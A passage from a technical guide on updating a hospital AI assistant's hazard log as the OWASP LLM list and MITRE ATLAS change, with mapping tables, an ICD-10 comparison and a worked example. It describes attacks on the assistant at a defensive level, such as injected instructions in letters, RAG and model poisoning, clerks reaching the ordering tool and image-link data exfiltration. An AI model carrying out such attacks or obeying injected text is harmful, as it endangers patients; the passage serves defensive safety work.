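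False alarms also make reviewers less attentive, just as monthly full reviews would. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a systematic review of published methods for keeping safety cases up to date, finds that existing methods flag more elements than a change affects. Flagging too many elements is better than flagging too few, but only while reviewers still take each flag seriously.

The team can't calculate recall from the analysis alone, because someone has to read the 46 unflagged records to find the one that should have been flagged.

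### Impact analysis in industry

Much of the evidence on how engineers do this work comes from conventional safety-critical systems, such as aircraft and factory controls. The broadest survey is *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016). The researchers recruited practitioners through LinkedIn groups, mailing lists and personal contacts between November 2013 and January 2014, and received 97 valid responses from 28 countries and 16 application fields.

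Of the respondents who could answer for each type of document, 56% said they analysed the effects of a change in a safety case fully by hand, compared with 32% for source code. The figure was highest, at 68%, for assumptions and operating conditions. A catalogue citation in a safety case is closest to these, because it specifies which attacks the argument covers.

Of the 90 people who answered the question on difficulties, half said they had insufficient tool support in most or all of their projects, and a third said they had trouble that often determining how a change affected safety. More experienced people showed only a weak tendency to report fewer problems. One respondent described trace links without explanations, so nobody could tell whether a change undermined the original justification. A hazard log has the same problem if its citations field contains only codes.

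In the survey, 29% of respondents said that changes had affected their safety cases in few projects or none. This is the most worrying result, because a safety case refers to many other documents and changes in those should affect it often. De la Vara and colleagues offer three explanations: the other documents may have changed before anyone wrote the safety case, the changes may not have mattered to it, or companies may be failing to update it. They think many practitioners may not be managing changes to safety cases adequately. Their data can't show which explanation is right, and volunteers' recollections from 2013 are a poor guide to current practice. Still, the possibility that companies are failing to update their safety cases is a good reason to make the safety argument a separate question in every review.

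#### A tool that learns from earlier analyses

*From Bugs to Decision Support* (Borg, 2015) describes a trial of software that suggests what a change might affect, at a company that makes safety-critical automation systems. The company's developers had to fill in a form with 12 questions before they changed any code, half of which required them to name specific items, such as modified files, documents and test cases. Each form took between 15 minutes and several hours, and some developers saw it as a chore for the benefit of outside assessors.

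The tool, ImpRec, reuses the completed forms. When a developer enters a new problem report, ImpRec finds earlier reports with similar wording, follows their links to the documents that developers listed as affected at the time, and ranks the results.

In a simulation, ImpRec learned from 4,249 forms and then made suggestions for 596 later ones, which contained 320 links to requirements, tests and other items that weren't code. Its first ten suggestions included 40% of the affected items (recall 0.40), and about one suggestion in 20 was correct (precision 0.05). With 50 suggestions, the best configuration reached a recall of 0.54. The journal version, *Supporting Change Impact Analysis Using a Recommendation System* (Borg, Wnuk and colleagues, 2016), also reports that about 40% of the true impact was in the top ten.

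A perfect ranking would have reached only 0.80, because a fifth of the links led to items that no earlier form had mentioned. Like a search for citations, software that learns from past links misses items with no earlier mention. It can help with a revised entry that the log has cited for years, but not with an entry that MITRE added last month.

Borg then gave ImpRec to two development teams, one in Sweden and one in India. Ten people used it in 43 sessions. It listed 49 items that also appeared in their finished forms, but they overlooked 19 of these and rarely looked far past the top of the list. They also confirmed that 29 other suggested items were affected, though the forms omitted them. The forms had been carefully reviewed, and the simulation had treated forms like these as the correct answers. If such forms were often incomplete, some of ImpRec's apparent false alarms were real effects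 that people had missed, and its true precision was higher than 0.05.

A recall of 0.40 is far too low for the hospital to let a tool decide which records to review. The 29 extra items better support using such software for a second search, after a person has finished the first. The tool can then add records to the list but never remove any.

#### AI safety cases and language models

Tracing changes is harder in safety cases for AI systems because the system and the evidence about it can change quickly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which proposes reusable templates for such cases, discusses "dynamic" safety cases that take in new evidence throughout a system's life. The obstacles it lists include too much evidence from live operation, the difficulty of updating arguments automatically when the AI's behaviour changes, and a lack of common standards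 and tools. The hospital's problem is milder because its catalogues change at most monthly and a person can still read every change that matters. But a team that wanted to connect its safety case to live monitoring would face all three obstacles.

A language model could do part of what ImpRec did, and might avoid its blind spot. It could compare a description of a new attack with every record in the log, including those that describe a similar attack in free text without a code. ImpRec's results don't predict how well this would work, because ImpRec matched words and followed old links. The team can test the model on past catalogue changes, as it would test a filter, and calculate the model's recall against the results of full reviews.

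This model has to read the hazard log, so it shouldn't also see the publisher's text, which includes examples of prompt injection. The maintainer can write a short description of the change instead: "An agent can open a link that starts an action in another application on the same machine, even if that application isn't one of its tools." The maintainer then asks the model which hazards this might cause or which controls it might bypass. A model that does the job well should return H-07 and also the record on misdirected letters, which doesn't cite AML.T0053.

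## How to move a citation to a new release with a mapping table

If reviewers decide to cite a newer release, someone has to choose the new code. Many records in a large log cite the same few entries, so comparing each pair of entries once and recording the result in a mapping table, which relates the entries of one release to those of another, saves work. Each row needs the old code, the new code and the relation between the two entries, because the codes alone don't show whether the entries cover the same thing.

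### Five relations

A catalogue entry can be treated as the set of attacks and conditions it covers. Comparing an old entry with a possible successor then gives one of five results.

| Relation | Meaning | What to do with a citation of the old entry |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Both entries cover the same attacks and conditions | A script can add the new code |
| Broader | The new entry covers everything in the old one, and more | Add the new code after someone has considered the extra material |
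| Narrower | The new entry covers only part of the old one | Check whether the record's cause is in the part that remains |
| Overlapping | The entries share some content, but each also covers something the other doesn't | Check the cause and consider the extra material |
| No successor | No new entry shares any content with the old one | Keep the old citation and mark it as withdrawn |

Automatically replacing a citation with a "broader" entry can mislead readers, even though the record's cause still falls under the new entry. For example, a record may cite the 2023 entry Model Denial of Service for an outage, and a script may change this to Unbounded Consumption, LLM06 in the 2026 edition. The next reader may then assume that the team also considered runaway bills and cloned models, which the new entry also covers. If the team uses its codes to prove that it covered the whole list, the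 script has also created a false claim.

If the new entry is narrower than the old one or only overlaps it, the new citation may be false. A script can update the code without changing what the record implies only if the mapping table marks the two entries as "same" and someone has compared their texts, since entries with identical titles can differ in scope.

A script can also go wrong when every relation in the table is correct. Suppose the log contains codes from OWASP's 2025 list without the year, and the script works through the rows in order, replacing each old number with its 2026 number. It changes Supply Chain from LLM03 to LLM04. The next row changes every LLM04 to LLM05, including the one the script has just written. Two later rows change that to LLM10 and then LLM06, so the record on supply chains now cites Unbounded Consumption. Five of the ten subjects get the wrong number.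 Adding the year to each code prevents this, because a rule for "LLM04:2025" doesn't match "LLM04:2026".

### From the 2023 OWASP list to the 2026 list

The relations in this table are judgements based on OWASP's 2023 and 2025 texts and on Invicti's and Respan's summaries of the 2026 edition. A team should check them against the 2026 document before using them.

| 2023 entry | 2026 entry | Relation | Main reason |
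|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | LLM01 Prompt Injection | Broader | Adds instructions that persist in memory |
| LLM02 Insecure Output Handling | LLM10 Improper Output Handling | Broader | Adds terminals, automatic link fetching and insecure code from coding assistants |
| LLM03 Training Data Poisoning | LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | Broader | Covers data at any stage, including retrieval |
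| LLM04 Model Denial of Service | LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | Broader | Adds costs and model cloning |
| LLM05 Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | LLM04 Supply Chain | Broader | Adds model files that aren't what they claim to be |
| LLM06 Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Broader | Adds channels such as reasoning traces and response times |
| LLM07 Insecure Plugin Design | LLM03 Excessive Agency; LLM10 Improper Output Handling | Overlapping with both | See below |
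| LLM08 Excessive Agency | LLM03 Excessive Agency | Broader (close to "same") | Took over some of the material on plugins |
| LLM09 Overreliance | LLM07 Misinformation | Overlapping | Moved the focus from people's trust to false output |
| LLM10 Model Theft | LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | Overlapping | Covers cloning through queries, but not a copied weights file |

None of the ten relations is "same", so a script shouldn't update any 2023 citation by itself. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, the best candidate for "same" is Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, but even that is uncertain, although Invicti lists its scope as unchanged. OWASP wrote the 2025 entry in response to requests for guidance on RAG, while Respan describes a 2026 entry that also covers agents' memory and semantic caching, which reuses an earlier answer when a new question is similar enough.

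Published tables can hide such differences. Respan lists the 2023, 2025 and 2026 entries side by side, which helps in finding a candidate, but most of its rows don't include a relation. Model Denial of Service and Unbounded Consumption share a row, as do the two versions of Prompt Injection, so a reader could take both pairs as equivalent. Respan does mark Model Theft as "merged", while Real Python, a site for programmers, writes in its reference entry on the list that the 2025 edition "dropped" it. Each word fits part of the old entry, so "overlapping" describes the relation better.

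Hidden Context Exposure and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses don't appear in the table because no 2023 entry is their main predecessor. So a team that wants to claim coverage of the 2026 list also has to work backwards from its entries.

### The hard case of Insecure Plugin Design

Respan splits Insecure Plugin Design between two 2026 entries: Excessive Agency, for what a tool is permitted to do, and Supply Chain, for where the tool came from.

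The link from Insecure Plugin Design to Supply Chain is doubtful. The 2023 Insecure Plugin Design entry left third-party plugins to the supply chain entry, so a record that cited it correctly wasn't about the plugin's origin. Some teams may have cited it for a purchased plugin anyway. Moving their records to Supply Chain corrects that mistake, but it doesn't make Supply Chain a successor to Insecure Plugin Design.

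Improper Output Handling is a better candidate, although Respan doesn't connect it with plugins. The dose that the hospital's assistant sends to the ordering tool is model output, and the tool accepts it without checking it. OWASP had separate entries on output handling and plugins in 2023, so the two subjects already overlapped.

Excessive Agency may also have moved closer to the old entry. Respan reports that the 2026 text recommends sending privileged calls through a policy engine, which is ordinary software that uses fixed rules to recheck each call's purpose and arguments before the call runs. The engine could reject an order for 50 milligrams when the safe maximum is 10.

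The right successor depends on why a record cites the old entry. H-07 cites it because the ordering tool treats whatever the assistant sends as a clinician's request. That is mostly a problem of authority, which suggests Excessive Agency. If the team is equally worried that nobody checks the number, it should cite Improper Output Handling as well. A script can list every record that cites LLM07:2023 and show the stated reason next to both candidates, but a person has to choose the successor.

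### Why chained tables lose meaning

A team with one table mapping the 2023 release to 2025 and another mapping 2025 to 2026 might join them to avoid comparing the 2023 and 2026 texts. This works if the relation is "same" in both tables. With other relations, the joined result is often less certain than either mapping.

The 2023 OWASP entry Model Theft overlaps with Unbounded Consumption because both include cloning a model through queries. Unbounded Consumption overlaps with ATT&CK's technique Endpoint Denial of Service (T1499) because both include flooding a server that runs a model. This second overlap is partial, since only the OWASP entry includes cloning and only the ATT&CK technique includes attacks on ordinary web servers. Someone who follows both links therefore gets from a stolen model to a crashed server, which have nothing in common. A team that chose its controls this way might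 rely on a traffic limit to protect its secret weights.

The possible results follow from treating the entries as sets. The rows show the relation in the first step, and the columns the relation in the second.

| | Then broader | Then narrower | Then overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Broader** | Broader | Any relation, or nothing in common | Broader, overlapping, or nothing in common |
| **Narrower** | Any relation, but always some shared content | Narrower | Narrower or overlapping |
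| **Overlapping** | Broader or overlapping | Narrower, overlapping, or nothing in common | Any relation, or nothing in common |

In four of the nine combinations, the first and last entries may have nothing in common. Only two combinations, broader twice and narrower twice, determine how the two entries are related.

The World Wide Web Consortium built a similar caution into SKOS, its standard for linking vocabularies. Software may chain "exactMatch" links but not "closeMatch" links, because small differences would add up. For a hazard log, the safest method is to compare the pinned text directly with the newest version and use any intermediate tables only to find candidate matches. Comparing ten OWASP entries this way takes a few hours.

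### OWASP's appendix and crosswalk

OWASP publishes two sets of mappings, but both mainly connect its lists to other frameworks, so neither can replace a table that maps the 2023 edition to the 2026 one.

In OWASP's 2025 edition, each entry had its own links to related frameworks. Invicti reports that in 2026 OWASP replaced these links with one appendix that maps all ten risks to nine frameworks. SC Media also counts nine frameworks. They are ATLAS, ATT&CK, MITRE's list of software weaknesses (CWE), two NIST documents on AI risk, OWASP's lists for agents and for data security, OWASP's scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, and a set of controls from the Cloud Security Alliance. Cyber Security News leaves out the scoring system and lists eight.

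According to Invicti, OWASP drew each mapping from a fixed version of the relevant framework and cites those versions in a sources section. The version matters most for ATLAS, which has monthly releases. Invicti doesn't name the ATLAS release, so a maintainer who copies a code should also copy the release from OWASP's sources section.

The appendix probably uses a release older than 2026.07. OWASP dated its document 3 August, and the July ATLAS file contains entries that MITRE created on 31 July, which would have left OWASP three days to map them. If the appendix uses an earlier release, the appendix may include AML.T0058 or one of the other two techniques that disappeared from the catalogue in July. A maintainer would need that older release to look them up.

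The other resource is the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (OWASP, 2026), dated 1 September. It maps 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ISO standards and the EU AI Act.

A crosswalk can quickly fall out of date. In the notes for version 2.0.0 of the *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, an earlier release, project leader Emmanuel Guilherme Junior lists 41 vulnerabilities from three source lists. The LLM entries come from the 2025 edition. He cites version 4.0.3 of ASVS, although OWASP's own citation example for that standard already uses 5.0.0, and he gives no version for ATLAS.

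The same notes contain a table that links the stages of a security test to OWASP codes without giving the edition. For example, the table links the reconnaissance stage to LLM07 and LLM01, and LLM07 makes sense there only as the 2025 edition's System Prompt Leakage. The edition appears elsewhere in the notes, but anyone who copies only the table into a hazard log will lose it.

The project has a script that checks its sources for changes every week. OWASP's September summary doesn't give the edition of the LLM list used in the current crosswalk, and the ten additional vulnerabilities could come from the 2026 list or another list of ten. A maintainer should therefore check the edition before using any row.

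The crosswalk's rows also mean something different from the rows of a mapping table between editions. Guilherme Junior describes each file as showing which controls in a framework address a given vulnerability. A control isn't equivalent to the attack it addresses, nor is it a broader or narrower version of that attack. The hospital could use the crosswalk to find missing controls for H-07, but it shouldn't replace a cited cause with a control.

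### ATT&CK's transition guidance

MITRE has given its users more help with moving between releases than OWASP has. In July 2020 it reorganised ATT&CK around sub-techniques, which changed the codes of many techniques at once. It published a crosswalk that linked the old techniques to the new structure and listed the type of change for each one, in formats that both people and programs could read.

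In the simple cases, the subject stayed the same and only its code changed. PowerShell, for example, went from T1086 to T1059.001. Other cases needed a decision. MITRE deprecated T1175, which covered two related Windows mechanisms for communication between programs, and its description now directs readers to a separate sub-technique for each. A record that cited T1175 for only one mechanism needs only one of the new codes, but you can't tell which from the old code alone.

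In April 2026, ATT&CK version 19 added sub-techniques to the section on industrial control systems. MITRE revoked nine techniques in that section and named a sub-technique to replace each one. "System Firmware" became "Modify Firmware: System Firmware", which is probably the same subject in a new place. "Spoof Reporting Message" became "Unauthorized Message: Reporting Message". The maintainer should read both texts in this case, because an unauthorised message need not be a fake one. The revoked-by links in the data identify the successor but don't show whether the scope has changed.

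The split of Defense Evasion in the same release is harder to handle with a table. Both successors are narrower than the old tactic, and one of them, Stealth, kept its code, TA0005. A script that looks for missing codes therefore won't flag citations of TA0005, and a record that cites it for an attacker who switches off logging will now appear to be about hiding. MITRE explained its reasons for the split in a March blog post and published transition guidance with the release.

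If the record also cites a technique, the maintainer can look up which tactic that technique belongs to in version 19. If it cites only TA0005, the maintainer has to rely on the reason written in the record.

### The move from ICD-9 to ICD-10

Health care has far more experience with this problem than AI security does. On 1 October 2015 the United States switched its diagnosis codes from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM, two national versions of the International Classification of Diseases. The number of codes rose from about 14,000 to about 69,000. To help with the change, the federal government published General Equivalence Mappings, with one file for converting old codes to new ones and another for converting new codes to old ones.

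About 24% of the ICD-9 codes had an exact one-to-one match in these files, while only about 5% of the ICD-10 codes had one in the other direction. These are largely the same pairs, roughly 3,500 of them, and the second percentage is lower because ICD-10 has many more codes. Most of the remaining rows were approximate matches. The files marked these, along with codes that had no match and codes that needed a combination of several others, so a program could identify which rows were safe to apply.

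Boyd and colleagues (2013), in *The Discriminatory Cost of ICD-10-CM Transition Between Clinical Specialties*, analysed the mappings as a network. They classed 36% of them as "convoluted", meaning that several old and new codes were entangled and mapping a code forward and back might not return the original. The share ranged from 5% in haematology to 60% in obstetrics and injuries. In their sample of 24,008 emergency department visits, convoluted codes accounted for 27% of the costs.

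Much of the difficulty came from information missing from the old codes. Unlike ICD-9 codes, ICD-10 codes for a broken wrist specify left or right. No table can supply that detail, so a coder has to go back to the patient's notes. Some terms also kept their names but changed meaning. ICD-9 treated a heart attack as acute for up to eight weeks and ICD-10 for up to four, so a count of acute heart attacks could fall without any change in patients' health.

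The percentages don't apply to threat catalogues, which are much smaller and change for different reasons. The spread between specialties is more useful, because it suggests that an average is a poor guide to a particular team's records. In the OWASP table above, three of the ten rows are overlapping, but a log for a system built around plugins could have most of its citations in one of them. In a hazard log, the equivalent of the hospital's patient notes is the description of the cause in each record, together with the reason for the citation, and a team that kept only codes has neither to go back to.

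The mappings also went out of date, because the government stopped updating them after the 2018 edition while ICD-10-CM continued to change every year. A mapping table for a hazard log should therefore include its own date and author, and the exact releases it maps from and to.

### Keep the old citation

American hospitals didn't have to translate their old bills when ICD-10 replaced ICD-9 in October 2015. The date of service determined the code set, so a clinic that saw a patient on 30 September used ICD-9 even if it sent the bill in October. The maintainer of a hazard log can likewise keep the old citation, add the new one, and date both.

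If the team decides on 4 December 2026 that Excessive Agency is the best successor for H-07, the two citations could look like this:

| Field | Old citation | New citation |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | LLM07:2023, Insecure Plugin Design | LLM03:2026, Excessive Agency |
| In use from | 5 November 2024 | 4 December 2026 |
| In use until | 4 December 2026 as a cause; no end date as the origin | Still in use |
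| Relation | Not applicable | Overlapping with LLM07:2023 |
| What the new entry leaves out | Not applicable | Most of the material on how developers build a plugin |
| Decided by | The 2024 safety team | Names of the maintainer and the engineer |

In 2024 the clinical safety officer accepted the remaining risk on the basis of the 2023 text, and an assessor in 2030 may want to know whether that decision was reasonable. If the maintainer had overwritten the code, the officer would appear to have relied on a document that OWASP published almost two years later. The assessor might then criticise the officer for ignoring advice that didn't yet exist, or give the officer credit for considering it.

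If the codes have start dates but no end dates, a reader who finds both codes in the field can't tell whether the team considers both current or forgot to remove one.

Mistakes need slightly different treatment. If the team finds that it should have cited the supply chain entry in 2024, it should leave the old citation in place and mark it as an error, with the date of the correction. The old citation shows that the officer read the wrong entry, which may bear on whether the decision was sound.

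Keeping superseded citations makes the citations field longer with each edition, and a record with a dozen of them is tiresome to read. The log can show only current citations by default and keep the others one click away. Searches by code should still cover all of them, so that a maintainer who learns of a problem with the 2023 text can find the records that once relied on it.

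## A worked example: bringing a 2024 hazard log up to date

A second hypothetical hospital uses the same kind of assistant as the hospital with record H-07. Its safety team wrote a hazard log for the assistant on 18 March 2024. The log has 12 records and 16 citations, and every citation is a bare identifier. In the week of 30 November 2026, a maintainer updates the log using OWASP's edition of 3 August 2026 and ATLAS release 2026.07. A real team would start by downloading the newest ATLAS file.

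| Record | Hazard | Cause, as written in 2024 | Severity, likelihood | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-01 | An order with a wrong dose stands in the ordering system | Hidden text in a scanned letter instructs the assistant | 4, 2 | LLM01; AML.T0051.001 |
| R-02 | An order that no clinician asked for stands in the ordering system | An attacker gets the assistant to misuse the ordering plugin | 4, 2 | LLM07; AML.T0053 |
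| R-03 | A summary in the patient's record lacks an allergy | A message from the patient portal tells the assistant to leave it out | 5, 1 | AML.T0051.001 |
| R-04 | A draft reply to a patient contains dangerous advice | A user talks the assistant out of its instructions | 3, 2 | LLM01 |
| R-05 | An outsider has a patient's information | An email instructs the assistant to forward a letter with its mail plugin | 3, 2 | LLM01; AML.T0053 |
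| R-06 | An order stands under the wrong patient's name | The ordering plugin doesn't check the patient number it receives | 4, 2 | LLM07 |
| R-07 | A ward screen shows an altered drug chart | The chart page runs code contained in the assistant's output | 4, 1 | LLM02 |
| R-08 | A prescription the patient needs is missing from the ordering system | The assistant can cancel orders, which its task doesn't require | 4, 2 | LLM08 |
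| R-09 | An order that nobody has read is ready for the ward | Pharmacists approve drafts out of habit | 4, 3 | LLM09 |
| R-10 | A copy of the hospital's model is outside the hospital | An employee copies the weights file | 3, 1 | LLM10 |
| R-11 | An outsider has a working imitation of the model | Someone trains it on the assistant's answers | 2, 1 | AML.T0024.002 |
| R-12 | The assistant runs on a model that gives unsafe doses of one drug | Poisoned data or a poisoned model from a public source | 4, 1 | AML.T0019; AML.T0058 |

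The log lists two controls for the records about orders. A pharmacist checks each order before release, and the assistant can use only the tools on a fixed list.

The assistant runs on a server with no desktop applications and keeps no memory between sessions. It can place orders, send mail and read a regional medication list. In 2025 the hospital added a search of its treatment guidelines and let ward clerks use the assistant to sort letters, but nobody updated the log for either change.

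### Which releases the codes came from

The date shows that the nine OWASP citations refer to the 2023 edition, the only one OWASP had published by March 2024. The wording of the log is consistent with this. R-02 and R-06 mention a plugin next to LLM07, and R-10 mentions a weights file next to LLM10, which was Model Theft in the final text. An early draft used LLM10 for insecure plugins, so the team wasn't working from that draft.

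It is less certain which ATLAS release the log cites. MITRE's list of updates shows releases in January, March and October 2024 but doesn't give the days, so the team could have used the January or the March data. The choice makes little difference for these codes. AML.T0019 and AML.T0053 have the same text in CIRCL's older copy of the data as in a copy of MITRE's entries that includes later additions. MISP's update between the two did not change AML.T0051.001 and changed only the name of a link in AML.T0024.002. The maintainer records the release as "January or March 2024, inferred from date".

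AML.T0058 can't have come from either release. MISP added it in the same update as AML.T0059 to AML.T0063. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) announced four new techniques on 30 September 2024, and that update includes all four, although the announcement has "Erode Database Integrity" where the data has "Dataset". The data object for ATLAS 4.7.0 in dogesec's *ATLAS STIX Based Framework for AI* has a modification date of 1 October. So AML.T0058 almost certainly came out about six months after the team wrote the log.

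Suppose the spreadsheet's edit history shows that an engineer added the code to R-12 on 14 November 2024. The maintainer can then pin the citation to ATLAS 4.7.0, which leaves R-12 with citations from two releases under a single record date. Without the history, the maintainer could write only "October 2024 or later". A script that pinned every citation by its record's date would have assigned this citation to a release that didn't contain the code.

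### Six wrong subjects

If an assessor looks up the nine OWASP codes in the 2026 edition without updating them, only the three citations of LLM01 lead to the right subject.

| Record | Code | What the team meant | What the code means in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-02 | LLM07 | Insecure Plugin Design | Misinformation |
| R-06 | LLM07 | Insecure Plugin Design | Misinformation |
| R-07 | LLM02 | Insecure Output Handling | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
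| R-08 | LLM08 | Excessive Agency | Hidden Context Exposure |
| R-09 | LLM09 | Overreliance | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
| R-10 | LLM10 | Model Theft | Improper Output Handling |

All six codes are valid in the 2026 edition, so checking their format would not reveal the mistake. A careful reader would probably question R-10, because output handling has nothing to do with an employee copying a file. R-07, R-08 and R-09 look almost as odd. The mistake is easiest to miss in R-02 and R-06, where Misinformation is a believable cause.

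Reading the log against the 2025 edition would have done less damage. Four of the nine references would have pointed to a different subject, and LLM09 and LLM10 would have pointed to entries that partly covered what the team meant.

### What happened to the seven ATLAS citations

| 2024 code and title | Records | In release 2026.07 | Class of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0051.001 Indirect | R-01, R-03 | Same code, title and subject | None that affects the records |
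| AML.T0053 LLM Plugin Compromise | R-02, R-05 | AI Agent Tool Invocation, same code | Renamed; scope widened |
| AML.T0024.002 Extract ML Model | R-11 | Extract AI Model, same code | Renamed |
| AML.T0019 Publish Poisoned Datasets | R-12 | Missing; subject now in AML.T0115.000 | Merged |
| AML.T0058 Publish Poisoned Models | R-12 | Missing; subject now in AML.T0115.001 | Merged |

None of the seven leads to a wrong subject. Five lead to the right entry and two lead nowhere, which a script can report.

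MITRE has added more to AML.T0053 since 2024 than the passage on deep links. The 2024 text had two paragraphs, on connected plugins and what an attacker could do through them. In the July 2026 text, MITRE also notes that an agent may have tools its users can't reach directly, and that an attacker may use the agent to reach them. MITRE may have added this in September 2025, when it renamed the entry. A maintainer who had read only about the July revision would have checked for deep links but not for this change.

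The maintainer has to judge which codes succeed the two missing ones. AML.T0115.000 is well supported as the successor to AML.T0019, because the entry on expired web domains linked to AML.T0019 in the 2024 data and now links to AML.T0115.000. For AML.T0058, the maintainer has to compare the texts. The *Publish Poisoned Models* page in MITRE's D3FEND catalogue still has the old definition, which covers publishing a new model, or a poisoned variant of an open-source one, to a public registry or code repository. AML.T0115.001 covers that and also lists the parts of a model an attacker might alter, including its configuration and serialized code, so the relation is "broader".

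D3FEND also still has a page for the other missing entry, MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Datasets*. A team that saved nothing in 2024 can use both pages, but they aren't exact copies of the 2024 text. They refer to "AI Supply Chain Compromise", which was called "ML Supply Chain Compromise" in 2024, so their hashes would differ.

### Ten reviews and two clerical updates

Under the first hospital's trigger table, a wider scope, a split or a merger calls for a review. Thirteen of the 16 citations need one. These are four from ATLAS and all nine from OWASP, where no 2023 entry has an identical successor in 2026. The other three citations, two of AML.T0051.001 and one of AML.T0024.002, need only clerical work.

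Of the twelve records, R-03 and R-11 get a clerical update and the other ten get a review. All ten reviews are late. For hazards of severity 4 or 5, the deadline for reviewing changes in the 2026 OWASP edition was 17 August.

R-11 passes without a review even though MITRE now marks model extraction as "Realized", because the rule treats a first maturity label as a starting value. That is tolerable for a hazard of severity 2, but the likelihood rating of a severe hazard would be worth rechecking.

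| Record | Question raised by the new text | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-01 | Can an injected instruction persist in memory? | The assistant keeps no memory | No change |
| R-02 | Can users reach a tool through the assistant that they can't reach themselves? | Yes, clerks can reach the ordering tool | Likelihood 2 to 3; new control |
| R-04 | Can an injected instruction persist in memory? | The assistant keeps no memory | No change |
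| R-05 | Does the assistant open links, or give clerks a mail account they lack? | Neither | No change from its own citations |
| R-06 | Which 2026 entry covers a plugin that checks nothing? | Improper Output Handling | No change |
| R-07 | Does any page fetch links or images from the assistant's output? | The chart page fetches images from any address | New cause and control in R-05 |
| R-08 | Does Excessive Agency still cover an unneeded permission? | Yes | No change |
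| R-09 | Does Misinformation cover approval out of habit? | Partly, as misplaced trust in fluent text | No change |
| R-10 | Does any 2026 entry cover a copied weights file? | No | Keep the 2023 citation |
| R-12 | Could the model file change without anyone noticing? | Yes, because a script fetches it by name | New control |

R-02 and R-06 cited the same code but need different replacements. R-02 concerns who may use the tool, so the team cites Excessive Agency. R-06 falls under output handling because it involves a number that nobody checks.

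The review of R-07 leads the team to update R-05, the hazard that an outsider has a patient's information. The chart page removes code from the assistant's output, so the drug chart is safe from the attack in R-07. But the page loads images from any address, so an attacker could use an image link to send private data out, as MITRE describes in AML.T0077 (LLM Response Rendering). The team adds this cause to R-05, and an engineer limits the page to images from the hospital's own server. The fix takes effect the same day, so the likelihood in R-05 stays at 2.

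In R-12, the weakness is a script that downloads the hospital's base model from a public registry by name, without specifying a version. MITRE's revised entry on masquerading (AML.T0074) describes attackers who take over a name after its owner deletes or changes it, so that systems with "stale, unpinned identifiers" fetch the attacker's file. The team changes the script to fetch one fixed revision and verify its checksum.

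A matching checksum shows that the file is the one the publisher released, but the publisher could have released a poisoned file. The team therefore looks at another new entry, AML.T0018.003, in which the attacker leaves the model's weights unchanged but alters the template that assembles the model's input text, which is stored in the same file. The hospital's acceptance tests, which had covered only the model's answers, now include a comparison of the template. The file in use passes both checks, and the likelihood stays at 1.

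### The change note for R-02

R-02 is the only record whose rating changes. Its note reads as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | R-02: an order that no clinician asked for stands in the ordering system |
| Change considered | AML.T0053, from the January or March 2024 release (inferred) to 2026.07 |
| Class | Renamed; scope widened by deep links and by tools that users can't reach themselves |
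| Review due | Deep links: 14 August 2026. Tools out of users' reach: mid-October 2025, if MITRE added the passage in the September 2025 release |
| What the attack needs | Either a way to open links, or a user who may not place orders but can instruct the assistant |
| Finding | The assistant can't open links. Ward clerks have used it since May 2025, and the ordering tool runs under the assistant's own account, so it accepts requests that began with a clerk |
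| Evidence | Tests on 2 December 2026. A clerk's test login placed an order for a test patient. Three kinds of link failed to open |
| Effect on controls | The fixed tool list doesn't help, because the ordering tool is on it. The pharmacist still sees the order, but not who asked for it |
| Cause added | Someone with a clerk's login asks the assistant to place an order |
| Rating | Severity stays at 4. Likelihood rises from 2 to 3 |
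| New control | The ordering tool checks the user's own right to place orders before each call. Owner: head of clinical systems. Due 18 December 2026 |
| Until then | Pharmacists phone the ward about every order that has no named clinician |
| Safety case | The claim "only clinicians can place orders through the assistant" is suspect until the clerk test fails |
| Old citations | LLM07:2023 and AML.T0053 (2024 text), in use as causes until 3 December 2026 |
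| New citations | LLM03:2026, overlapping with LLM07:2023; AML.T0053 in release 2026.07, broader than the 2024 text |
| Decided by | Names of the maintainer, the engineer and the clinical safety officer, 3 December 2026 |
| Reopen if | The new control is in place and tested, another group of users gets access, or the assistant gets a new tool |

The hospital, not the catalogue, created this fault when it gave clerks access in 2025. That change alone should have prompted a review of R-02. Instead, the new text in AML.T0053 led someone to ask the right question 19 months later.

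### Three new entries

MISP's older copy of the ATLAS data ended at AML.T0057. Of the 101 techniques in the July 2026 file, 56 are numbered above AML.T0058, so more than half of the techniques are newer than this log. The example screens three entries.

**Memory (AML.T0080.000)** covers attackers who plant instructions in memory that a model carries from one session to the next. The maintainer dismisses it and records the reason, "no memory between sessions".

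**AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099)** needs a data source that the agent's tools read and an attacker can alter. The regional medication list qualifies because every GP practice in the area can edit it. A false current dose in the list could lead the assistant to draft a wrong order, which R-01 already covers, so the team adds the false dose to R-01 as a cause. The pharmacist checks doses against the hospital's own chart, not the regional list, so that control still works and the rating doesn't change.

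In **RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070)**, an attacker puts manipulated documents where a retrieval system will index them. The guideline search reads a shared folder where any member of staff can save files. MITRE notes that an attacker can write the content so that it always comes up for a particular query. One false page could therefore corrupt the results for one drug while searches about every other drug looked normal.

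The 12 existing records don't cover the result. A clinician who reads a false guideline might enter the wrong order by hand, with no order from the assistant involved. The log needs a new record:

| Field | R-13 |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The assistant presents a false treatment guideline as one of the hospital's own |
| Cause | Someone saves a manipulated document in the folder that the guideline search reads |
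| Rating | Severity 4, likelihood 2, because the attacker needs a staff login |
| New controls | Only the guideline editors can save files in the folder; each answer shows the document's approval number |
| Citations | AML.T0070 (ATLAS 2026.07); LLM09:2026, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |

The folder also fits AML.T0099, where MITRE includes knowledge bases and search indexes, but the team cites AML.T0070 because it describes this arrangement more closely. The log now uses LLM09 for two different risks, Overreliance in the old citation of R-09 and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses in R-13. Readers can tell them apart only by the year.

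### The log in December 2026

All ATLAS codes in this table refer to release 2026.07. The log itself gives the release with each code.

| Record | Rating | Citations in use | Change to the record |
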